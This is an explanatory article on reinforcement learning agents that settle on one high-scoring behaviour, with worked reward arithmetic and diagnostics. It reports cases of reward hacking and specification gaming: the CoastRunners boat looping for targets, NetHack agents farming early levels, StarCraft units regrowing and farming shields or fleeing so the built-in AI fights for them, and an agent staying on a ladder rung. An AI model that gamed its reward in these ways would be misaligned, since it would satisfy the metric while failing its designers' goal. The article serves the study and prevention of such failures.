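# When a game-playing agent settles on one high-scoring behaviour: finding the cause and judging the reward

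## What it means for a game agent to settle on one behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The method produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It has also produced many programs that find one high-scoring behaviour in a game, repeat it, and do almost nothing else, even when their designers would have much preferred something safer or more useful.

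The best-known case comes from a boat-racing computer game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program the company trained to play it. Most human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

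The trained boat circled widely in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. It knocked over the same three targets repeatedly, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. Even so, its score was on average about 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

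The designers had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games because they assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The assumption was reasonable, since a person who hits targets along the course and then crosses the finish line both scores and races reasonably well. It failed because the targets reappeared after being hit, and a boat in the lagoon could reach three of them without advancing along the course.

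### The basic terms, applied to the boat

The *agent* is the program that chooses the actions, and its environment is everything it acts on. OpenAI trained the boat on a platform it had released the same month. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that an agent on this platform received the screen's pixels and sent back keyboard and mouse commands, much as a person would.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can give the same action every time a situation occurs, or it can assign probabilities, so that the agent steers left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. In modern game agents, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a choice of key. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a race from the starting line until the game or the experimenter stops it.

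The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number after each action. On Universe, a game with an on-screen score came with a more or less ready-made reward function, because separate image-reading software read the score and passed it to the agent. This was practical because every game stores its internal data differently, and the score is often the only measure of success an outsider can access. It also meant that training pushed the boat in CoastRunners only towards earning points, under a scoring system designed to entertain human players.

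Training does not push the agent to maximise each reward separately. It pushes up the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. The symbol γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after r₁ counts for about 35 percent of its full amount; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90 percent. The return allows an agent to learn to give up some reward now for more later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. The drone earns the most reward in the short run by hovering over a crowd of users, but when its battery is low,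 it may do better over the whole mission by flying off to recharge.

*Exploration* means trying actions whose value is uncertain to learn how good they are. In one simple method, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Bista notes that an agent that never explores may get stuck with a mediocre behaviour. Exploring too much wastes time and may do damage.

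### How trial and error makes a habit

OpenAI did not publish a step-by-step history of the boat's training, but the general mechanism is well understood, and the training probably went roughly as follows.

At the start the policy is close to random. The Universe announcement describes agents of the period as left to "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" while they learn to repeat whatever happened to earn reward. Eventually the boat hits a target and the score goes up. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network slightly, so that the key presses that came just before the points become more likely when the screen looks similar. When an action leads to less reward than usual, the algorithm makes that action less likely.

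This explains why a boat would steer at a target in front of it, but not why it would loop. Many learning algorithms also estimate the return to expect from each situation, and they give an action credit for leading to a promising situation even when the action earns nothing immediately. Once the lagoon has a high estimate, the turn that brings the boat back to it gains credit. Then the approach to that turn gains credit, and so on backwards until every part of the circle has credit. The boat can therefore learn to circle even if the game rewards only the targets, as long as each part of the circle leads to the next target.

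A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, so its behaviour then strengthens the habit. A boat that spends most of its time in the lagoon gathers most of its new experience there, so its timing improves but it learns very little about the far side of the course.

Recent theory suggests that some narrowing of this kind may be close to a default. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) contains a theorem about reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether a model's answer is right. The theorem describes how strategies compete during training. A *strategy* here is a recognisable way of playing or solving that groups many similar sequences of actions. Under certain conditions, including a small learning rate and a success rate that stays strictly between 0 and 100 percent, one strategy very probably holds nearly all of the model's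 probability for a given problem after an initial period. The theorem's conditions are fairly specific, and it does not cover boats or game scores. But if something similar holds for game agents, then a *collapse*, meaning the concentration of nearly all of an agent's play on one strategy, is only weak evidence that anything is wrong with the reward, because a good strategy can crowd out its rivals just as a bad one can.

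People who watch a collapsed agent usually describe its behaviour with a short rule, such as "keep circling". Here, *heuristic* means a simple rule of play like this one, which covers most of the situations the agent meets. The rule is an observer's summary. The agent has a network that turns pixels into key presses, and no part of that network has to correspond to the words "keep circling". The summary can mislead because it leaves out the timing, which was much of the boat's skill, and doesn't describe what the boat would do if a collision threw it out of the lagoon and back onto the open course.

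### Proxy rewards and specification gaming

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not the reward function captures it. A *proxy reward* is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the intended goal. In CoastRunners, the intended goal was to finish the race well, and the proxy was the game score. Designers use proxies because, as OpenAI put it, capturing exactly what we want an agent to do is often difficult or infeasible, and an imperfect measure often works well enough.

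Sometimes researchers have hardly any choice but to reward something other than winning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, discusses the dungeon game NetHack. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but learning agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore commonly use the game score, which goes up when the agent kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly without progressing towards the amulet.

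In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They also point out that whether it counts as a failure depends on the researcher's aim. Someone testing a learning algorithm may be pleased to see it find an obscure way to score, since finding ways to score is the algorithm's job, but the same result is useless to someone who wanted a boat to finish a race. A stronger algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

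The boat circled because of the lagoon as well as the reward function. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. This seems right. A rule such as "points for each item along the path" can look harmless but become exploitable once the items reappear. Their example from StarCraft II, a strategy game, has the same structure. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recharge. The agents learned to leave those units alive, let the shields recover, and damage them again.

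The boat's behaviour also turns up in a much simpler game. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a miniature boat race on a five-by-five grid. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The environment also keeps a second score, which measures real performance and which the agent never receives. An agent can collect the 3 points repeatedly by stepping on and off a single arrow tile while the second score stays at zero. According to the paper, an agent trained only on the points discovers this trick by itself. This is modest evidence, since the paper mentions it only in passing to explain why it trains its own agents on the second score, but it suggests that the boat's behaviour in the lagoon was not peculiar to one game's design.

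Accounts of the original case differ on a detail that affects how to repair such an agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate progress that a designer adds to make a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, the targets were how the game keeps score. A designer can remove a shaping reward that backfires and return to the original reward. The CoastRunners team had no original reward to return to, so they would have had to supply one.

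People still cite the boat case partly because so many of them recognise their own problem in it. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls Amodei saying of the boat that "it explains the safety problem", and sees no difference between the boat and a present-day language model whose reward only roughly tracks helpfulness. That is a strong claim, because although both have a gap between proxy and goal, in a boat race anyone can see at a glance that something has gone wrong.

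### One symptom, several possible causes

CoastRunners is so memorable that it can bias a diagnosis. Someone who sees an agent repeat itself may conclude at once that the reward is faulty in the way that the boat's was. There are at least five possibilities:

- The reward pays most for the behaviour, and the agent has learned what the reward function in fact favours.
- The reward pays the same for good and bad behaviour, so accidents of training settle which one the agent picks up.
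- The reward omits a danger, so the agent takes risks that cost it nothing in training.
- The learner never found something better, although the reward would have paid more for it.
- The training opponents or levels were too narrow, and the behaviour suits only those.

More than one heading can apply to the same agent. The boat clearly belongs under the first, since circling outscored finishing. It may also belong under the third, because OpenAI does not mention any loss of points for catching fire, and any points the boat did lose were too few to make circling score worse than finishing. Lack of exploration does not explain why the boat failed to finish, since more exploration would probably have led it to the lagoon sooner.

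Suppose that a designer adds a bonus for crossing the finishing line, large enough that finishing scores more than circling, and the boat still circles. The behaviour looks the same on video, but the cause is now different. The boat may never have reached the line during training, in which case it has never received the bonus, and doubling the bonus will have no effect. The designer needs to get the boat there once or twice, perhaps by starting some episodes close to the finish.

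Other causes need different remedies. If two behaviours earn the same reward, extra exploration will let the agent find both but won't lead it to prefer the better one, so the designer has to give the better one a higher reward. If the reward leaves out a danger, longer training won't help either, because nothing in the agent's experience reflects the harm.

When an agent settles on one behaviour because its opponents are narrow, the reward may need no change. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with poker and some very simple games in which the researchers restricted one player until its every decision was forced. The learning agents then exploited that player, and the choices of one widely used type of agent became almost completely predictable. This collapse did not occur in Liar's Dice, a bluffing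 game in which the restricted player still had some strategic choices. Winning was a good thing to reward in all of these games, and the collapse came from the restrictions on the opponent.

A wrong guess about the cause can therefore do more harm than wasting a training run. A designer who rewrites a sound reward when the real problem was a lack of exploration may introduce an exploit, and then have two faults to fix. Even a correct fix can be followed by a new problem. After the StarCraft researchers blocked the shield trick, their agents found a way to break the game simulator.

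## How to confirm the collapse and decide whether it is a fault

Before looking for a cause, a designer should check that the agent has collapsed. A few video clips are weak evidence, since people tend to notice and remember the repeated behaviour. It is better to freeze the policy, so that it stops learning, and have it play a few hundred episodes from the usual range of starting positions. Running the same test on copies saved earlier in training, and on agents trained from other random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run), also helps. Five measurements of these episodes are useful, but none is conclusive alone.

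### Policy entropy

*Policy entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For a situation s it is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in that situation, and the sum runs over all the actions. The unit is the bit. An agent that always does the same thing in s has an entropy of 0 bits there, and one that picks among eight directions with equal probability has 3 bits. Designers usually average this figure over the situations the agent meets.

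The entropy calculation has to start from the action probabilities in each situation, because overall action counts can mislead. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives such counts for one program's trained fighting skill. It moved or attacked at close range in 66 percent of steps, attacked from a distance in 21.6 percent, waited in 11 percent and seldom did anything else. Those frequencies have an entropy of about 1.3 bits, but a policy with zero entropy in every situation could produce the same frequencies if, for example, it always shot in some situations and always waited in others.

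Policy entropy is also a poor indicator of strategy. An agent that waits for monsters on the first level of a dungeon may wander in random directions, which puts its entropy close to 3 bits per step even though it never leaves the level. Conversely, an agent with almost no entropy can play very differently from one episode to the next if the game generates a new dungeon each time.

### The share of episodes using each strategy

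A more direct approach is to label each episode with a strategy and count the labels. The labelling rule should be one that somebody else could apply, such as "spent more than 90 percent of its turns on the first level". In games where the agent moves through space, chance makes a single policy produce many slightly different paths. *What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the space into square cells and treats a chain of neighbouring cells as a "corridor". A designer can count two paths through the same corridor as one strategy.

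Suppose that a designer labels 100 episodes from an early copy of a NetHack agent and 100 from the final one:

| Strategy | Early copy | Final copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the first level | 40 | 94 |
| Descends and never turns back | 35 | 4 |
| Descends, sometimes returning to earlier levels | 25 | 2 |

The entropy formula works for strategies as well as for actions. For the final copy it gives

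0.94 × 0.089 + 0.04 × 4.64 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.38 bits

where 0.089, 4.64 and 5.64 are the values of −log₂ for the three shares. The early copy comes out at 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three strategies. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of strategies, which falls from 2.9 to 1.3. The final copy has therefore collapsed, even if it wanders at random on the first level and its policy entropy is high.

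The entropy depends on how the designer labels the strategies. If the designer splits the first row into "stays near the stairs" and "stays elsewhere", with 47 episodes each, the final copy's entropy rises to 1.32 bits even though its play is the same. It is safer to choose the labels before looking at the results, and to report the shares as well as the entropy. Rare strategies are also easy to miss. If a strategy never appears in 100 episodes, the agent may still use it up to about 3 percent of the time, at the 95 percent confidence level.

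### Which states the agent visits

Counting the places or game states an agent reaches requires no strategy labels. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues did this in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) for NetHack agents trained for 40 billion steps. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, entered a side branch called the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half its episodes. The entrance is somewhere on levels 2 to 4. The researchers think the agent probably learned to always descend and never turn back, so it could not find the entrance after passing it.

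In the same comparison, another method, which chooses among several preset reward functions as it plays, favoured one branch of the dungeon or another depending on the random seed. Its agents did not generally learn to move between the branches, but pooling the five seeds would make their play look varied. The designer should therefore count visits separately for each trained agent.

The places an agent visited don't show what it was trying to do. Hambro and colleagues point out that even if a program tries to keep its NetHack character on the first level, the character can fall through a hole or teleport by accident, so its record can include deeper levels. Two agents can also visit the same rooms, one to fight and the other to hide.

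### Episode length

Episode length is easy to record, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to watch some episodes. Length alone is hard to interpret, since a long episode may mean careful play or stalling, and a short one may mean a quick win or a quick death, so it helps to record how each episode ended. In the NetHack Challenge, 46 percent of the best neural entry's games ended with the program quitting. Hambro and colleagues found that some entries stopped a game once the score passed a certain point, to save evaluation time. They also found many deaths from starvation, which they attributed partly to programs that stayed near the surface and ran out of food.

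### A hidden performance measure beside the reward

A *hidden performance measure* is a score of how well the agent achieves the intended goal. Evaluators see this score, but the agent is not trained on it. The designer plots the score and the reward over training time on the same chart. If the reward climbs while the hidden measure stays flat, the agent is getting better at something other than the goal.

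*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses this arrangement for NetHack. Its agents receive the change in game score as their reward, but the paper also reports a progress measure from BALROG, a collection of game tests. BALROG uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player is to win after reaching the agent's dungeon level and experience level. The starting levels count as 0 percent and winning as 100 percent. *TextQuests* (2025) similarly measures progress in old text adventures, using a list of checkpoints on the way to the end of each game. In two of the games, *Moonmist* and *Witness*, a player can finish without getting the maximum score.

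A hidden measure is still a proxy and can have its own errors. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an early NetHack run by an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The agent dug to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1 and died there with a score of 576. Human players who get that deep are usually much stronger, so an estimate based on depth in human games would probably overrate this run.

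### Why concentration alone is no fault

If these measurements agree that the agent plays only one way, it may be doing what it should. When a single agent sees everything relevant and the rules and reward stay fixed, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* states this result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of such tasks.

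The reasoning is short. Let Q(s,a) be the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that randomises in s gets a weighted average of these values, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, an agent that goes left 70 percent of the time expects

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

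and an agent that always goes left expects 10. Applying this in every situation produces an optimal policy with an entropy of zero throughout. Randomising between two actions does no harm if they are exactly tied, but it never helps.

A designer would therefore expect policy entropy to fall late in training whether the agent is succeeding or failing. The theorem does not imply that the optimal policy uses only one strategy, because the best action can differ between situations. But if every episode starts identically and the game contains no chance, an agent that never randomises will play the same episode every time, which can be optimal.

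The conditions do matter. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that when an agent sees only part of the situation and has no memory, its best policy may have to randomise. Imagine two rooms that look identical, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that always goes left never gets out of the second room, whereas one that tosses a coin at each step eventually gets out of both. (An agent with a memory could simply try left and then right.)

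Opponents make a bigger difference. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a worst-case result of −1 for any non-random policy in this game and 0 for choosing each option a third of the time. A partly predictable player, who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper. Players need to randomise because they choose at the same time. Littman notes that in games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, some non-random policy always does at least as well as the best random one.

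Littman also tested this on a small soccer game in which two players move simultaneously on a four-by-five grid. He trained two agents with Q-learning, which looks for non-random policies, and both won over 99 percent of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then froze each agent and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither agent won any games against its challenger. Two agents trained with a variant that can learn to randomise, which had also done very well against the random opponent, won 35 and 37.5 percent of their games against their challengers.

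### Two cases in which the reward looked healthy

In the NetHack Challenge, the competition mentioned earlier, high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues present this as learned behaviour, but the organisers' report suggests that people at least partly decided on it.

Hambro and colleagues ranked the programs by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. No program came close to winning, so the median decided the ranking. The organisers also made every program play all the game's starting characters, from sturdy Valkyries to feeble Tourists. Doing better in the best games doesn't raise a median, so the teams had a strong reason to raise the scores of their weak characters, which are safest near the surface. The report says that some programs stayed on the top levels intentionally, and that many teams pursued score "at the expense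 of progressing into the dungeon". The top three programs overall were hand-written. The best neural entry, one of two that the report highlights for staying on the first level, used hand-written rules to choose among its skills.

This makes the case weaker evidence about what learning algorithms do by themselves, but it is still good evidence about the score. The winning program's median was 5,300 points, which the organisers place only just above beginner level. Among people, score goes with good play, and winning games average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. Matthews and colleagues add that weak monsters keep appearing on the first level, so an agent can raise its score there without limit. They instead reward their own agents for uncovering new parts of the map. The map is finite, so an agent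 eventually has to go down to earn more of this reward.

Agents trained this way had not solved NetHack when Matthews and colleagues wrote in April 2026, but other kinds of system have since won it. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra won on September 21, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns as a dwarven Valkyrie. It played through software it had written. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe the wins so far by AI agents and hand-written bots as narrow and reliant on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company, Antithesis, has a search system that finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80 percent of the game's random seeds.

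The other case comes from the StarCraft benchmark whose agents farmed recharging shields. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) gives each unit in a small battle its own agent, to test fine control such as several units focusing their fire on one enemy. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping rewards. Rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them. The simulator then handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, which fought the battle for them. The team changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

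Win rate would have been a poor hidden measure here because it would have risen with the reward. A suitable one would have counted only the battles the agents won while keeping control of their units. A map of the units' positions or a count of the steps on which the agents' commands had any effect would have quickly exposed the trick.

### The criterion

A collapse is a fault when an available strategy does better on the intended goal. A strategy is available if the agent could carry it out under the game's rules, with the controls and information it has. An example can come from a human player, a hand-written program, an earlier copy of the agent or an agent trained with another seed. Antithesis's result is weaker evidence that a strategy is available, because the winning path a search system finds may depend on luck that an agent playing a single game could not count on.

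Brindise and colleagues search for alternatives systematically. They train a separate policy for each corridor, and each policy stops earning reward once it leaves its corridor. They then keep the policies whose expected return is at least a chosen fraction of the best known. A designer could compare those policies on the hidden measure. But because the method selects policies by return, it can discard a strategy that serves the goal well and earns little reward. A designer with a faulty reward most needs to find such a strategy.

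Whether the collapse is a fault depends on how the designer states the goal. If the goal in NetHack is to win, staying on the first level is a fault, because an agent that stays there cannot win and one that descends has at least a small chance. This holds even if descending kills most Tourists early and lowers the median score. If the goal were only to keep a Tourist alive for a thousand turns, staying near the surface might be the right policy. In StarCraft, agents that fought their own battles and won fewer of them would still have served the researchers' goal better. Always playing rock is a fault against an opponent who adapts, but no strategy does better against one who always plays scissors.

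## How to work out which behaviour the reward pays most for

Once a designer knows that the agent is ignoring a better strategy, the easiest cause to check is the reward, because the check needs only arithmetic and no training. The designer compares the reward for the repeated behaviour with the reward for the better strategy. If the repeated behaviour earns more, the agent has learned what training pushed it to learn, and longer training will only make it more skilful at the wrong thing. If the better strategy earns clearly more, the fault probably lies in exploration or in the training opponents.

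The comparison has four steps:

1. List the candidate strategies. These should include the behaviour the agent has settled on, the behaviour the designer wants, and some crude ones, such as standing still, ending the episode at once, or repeating whichever paying event comes round fastest.
2. Write down when each strategy earns a reward, and how much.
3. Compute the return of each strategy, both with and without the discount factor used in training.
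4. Vary the numbers that the designer could change or is unsure of, and find the values at which the ranking flips.

Designers tend to leave out crude strategies that few people would think of, such as going round in circles to win a race. As Dharna and colleagues point out, designers often assume that an agent will approach a task roughly as a person would.

### A worked example

In an invented boat race with a limit of 300 steps, a loop beside the starting line takes 20 steps to sail and earns 30 points at the end of each circuit. Sailing the course to the finish takes 200 steps and earns 10 points every 20 steps, plus 500 at the finishing line, where the episode ends.

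Without discounting, the two returns are

loop = 30 × (300 / 20) = 450

finish = 10 × (200 / 20) + 500 = 600

With a limit of 300 steps, finishing returns 150 points more than the loop. Each extra step adds 1.5 points to the loop's return, while the return from finishing stays at 600, so the loop would return more at any limit above 400 steps. If a designer doubled the limit to 600 steps, perhaps to give slow boats time to finish, the loop would return 900 points.

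In the discounted version, a payment at step 20 counts for γ²⁰ of its full amount, one at step 40 for γ⁴⁰, and so on. (The formula given earlier for the return leaves the first reward whole. Using it here would raise both totals by about 1 percent and leave the ranking alone.) Payments that arrive every 20 steps form a geometric series, which has a short formula:

loop = 30 × (γ²⁰ + γ⁴⁰ + … + γ³⁰⁰) = 30 × γ²⁰(1 − γ³⁰⁰) / (1 − γ²⁰)

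finish = 10 × γ²⁰(1 − γ²⁰⁰) / (1 − γ²⁰) + 500 × γ²⁰⁰

With γ at 0.99, γ²⁰ is about 0.818, γ²⁰⁰ about 0.134 and γ³⁰⁰ about 0.049. The loop is then worth about 128 points, and finishing about 39 + 67 = 106, so the ranking has reversed even though the game is the same. Discounting to the start of the race reduces the 500 points at the finish to 67, while the first few circuits of the loop keep most of their value.

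A discount factor of 0.99 is ordinary. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used it in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to train agents on games that had no discounting of their own, and the experiments in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* used it too. A designer who compares only the total scores would conclude that finishing the invented race gives the most reward, and might then look for an exploration problem that does not exist.

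The flip points show how much room there is for error. With the 300-step limit, the loop earns a higher return than finishing at any discount factor below about 0.9932. Without discounting, finishing becomes the better choice once its bonus exceeds 350 points, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the bonus has to exceed about 666. Lowering the step limit doesn't help at 0.99, because the loop still earns more at every limit that leaves enough time to finish.

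Combinations of strategies belong on the list too:

| Strategy | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Sail straight to the finish | 600 | 106 |
| Circle until time runs out | 450 | 128 |
| Circle five times, then finish | 750 | 124 |

Without discounting, the last strategy beats both of the simple ones. It also beats endless circling at any longer time limit, since an agent can circle until 200 steps remain and then leave. But the agent must know how much time is left. An agent with no memory that sees only the water around it cannot tell its first circuit from its fifth, so it can only choose between circling and finishing.

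The table also assumes competent play. Suppose the boat collects all the small rewards along the course but crosses the line in time only with probability p. Without discounting, finishing is then worth 100 + 500p, which exceeds the 450 from circling only if p is above 0.7. A half-trained boat that usually misses the line therefore does better by circling, even if the reward favours finishing for a boat that can do it reliably.

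If a real game's rewards are too complicated to work out on paper, the designer can play each candidate strategy by hand or with a short script, and log the reward at every step.

### Rewards that renew themselves

The loop earns the most reward in the invented race because its reward keeps reappearing, as the targets in CoastRunners did. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recharge exploited the same kind of reward, and the published rules let us calculate that reward fairly exactly.

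By default, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* gives 1 point for each point of damage to the enemy, 10 for each enemy unit killed and 200 for winning the battle, then scales these rewards so that they total about 20. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that absorb damage before the unit loses health and recharge only while nobody is damaging them.

When only one enemy is left, killing it earns the agents one point for each point of its remaining health and shields, plus 210 points in bonuses. If they spare it, they give up the bonuses and the points for its health, but they earn another point for every shield point that grows back and is shot off again. Before discounting, sparing the unit therefore earns more than killing it once the regrown shield points exceed 210 plus its remaining health. Only the time limit caps the number of regrown points. Running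 out of time counts as a defeat, but under this reward the agents lose only the bonuses they failed to collect.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the switch happening during training. The paper tests MA-Trace, a learning algorithm that mastered every benchmark task except one. In that task, the agents control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The benchmark's designers intended the agents to shoot, run away from the pursuing Zealots, and shoot again. In the training run plotted in the paper, the agents were soon winning almost every battle. Then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

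These agents had already learned to win, so a failure to discover the better strategy cannot explain why they stopped winning. The intended strategy may have led them to the exploit, since running away gives the Zealots' shields time to recharge.

Farming until the last moment and then winning would have earned a still higher reward. The agents probably could not do this, because the benchmark's list of observations includes no clock and MA-Trace's standard agents had no memory.

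The ranking of returns shows where strong optimisation is likely to lead, but it doesn't predict what every learner will do, because a weaker or shorter training run may stop before that point. In the benchmark designers' tests, with the same default reward, the two best algorithms won 91 and 87 percent of their battles in this task. The 2021 result suggests that the designers' patch for the shield exploit did not remove it everywhere.

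The designer can check for unintended behaviour by working out the most that the intended behaviour could earn, then looking for episodes that earned more. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the same benchmark, notes that returns in the original can exceed the nominal maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate. A small excess may not indicate a problem, since shields also regenerate when the agent fights as intended, but a return of 40 would be hard to explain that way.

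### Novelty rewards and animated scenery

One way to stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly is to reward it only for things it has not seen before. The agent then has to move on to earn more, as long as each place eventually runs out of new things to see.

The reward did not run out for an agent trained on Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player travels between towns, catching and training creatures. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, so the developer, Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, added a reward for novelty. The program stored shrunken images of the screen. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored ones, and if none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

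The reward for new screens helped at first, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. Once outdoors, it settled on one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept combining into screens that the program counted as new.

For example, if a view contains five moving things that change independently, each with four possible appearances, an agent that stands still can see 4⁵ = 1,024 different screens. With ten moving things, it can see more than a million. The reward for new screens is finite, but the agent may never exhaust it during training. Walking to the next town also brings new screens, but the agent has to learn the route first.

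Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. The fix presumably worked because a few moving flowers change much less of the picture than a new street does. If the threshold were too high, the agent could get no reward for finding a new cave that looks much like the last one.

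Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching a television showing static. Dharna and colleagues say the Pokémon case arose only because a reward for novelty was combined with random animation and an agent that observed raw pixels. An agent that received only a list of the objects in view would not have detected the flowers changing shape, though it might have found another endless source of variety in its lists.

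The second of the four steps takes more care with a novelty reward, because each reward depends on what the agent has already seen. Estimating how many different rewarded screens each strategy can reach, and how fast, helps the designer compare strategies. The NetHack reward for uncovering the map is safer here because the map is finite, which limits how much reward the agent can collect from it.

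### Paying for a means to the goal

In chess, the goal is easy to separate from the means of reaching it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, suggests a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position. A player wants to protect the queen only as far as that helps to win, so this scheme gives no reward for keeping the queen. However, designers are often tempted to speed up learning by adding a shaping reward for promising positions.

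*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much harm such a reward can do. Its main example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* (the means) gives −1, and the *terminal goal* (the end) gives a large reward M. The agent can choose to move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. From the means it can move directly to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state. The paper judges policies by their long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

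Let M be 100 and ε be 1/50. One full round then takes 52 steps on average: 50 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. An agent that keeps going round earns

(0 + (−1) + 100) / 52 ≈ 1.9 points per step

An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst average possible.

Suppose a designer notices that every success passes through the means, and so gives the agent M/20, or 5 points, for each step it spends there. Under this new reward, going round earns (5 + 100) / 52 ≈ 2.0 points per step and staying at the means earns 5, so the best policy is to reach the means and never leave. Under the original reward, this policy earns −1 per step.

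The flip point is lower than it might seem. If the designer pays p at the means, staying there wins when

p > (p + M) / (1/ε + 2), which simplifies to p > εM / (1 + ε)

With these numbers the threshold is about 1.96, so a reward of 2 points for the means is enough to ruin the result, even when the end earns 100. The longer the agent goes between visits to the end, the smaller the reward for the means that will ruin it.

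Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example. They define the *value* of a state as the reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts optimally, and they consider proxy rewards that mix some of this value into the true reward. If the share of value stays above some fixed positive amount, however small, the best policy under the proxy stays at the means forever once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar trouble wherever a game has a highly rewarded state that the agent cannot visit often and a promising but poorly rewarded state that it can. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real environments. A game's designer can still easily check for the two conditions by working out how often the agent could collect each reward.

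Their closest real case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent trained with a reward function learned from human feedback. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent could get reward for that at most once, whereas it could get reward at every step by staying on the top rung.

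Nobody chose to reward the agent for the ladder, but a learned reward can do so unintentionally. In a common form of reward learning, people compare short clips of play, and they may reasonably prefer a clip that ends closer to success. The learning method assumes that they are judging only the rewards within each clip, so it can assign a high reward to a position that is merely promising. Marklund and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, this method recovers the value of each state instead of its reward. Because a learned reward has no written rule to check, the designer should run recordings of each candidate strategy through the reward model and plot the reward at every step.

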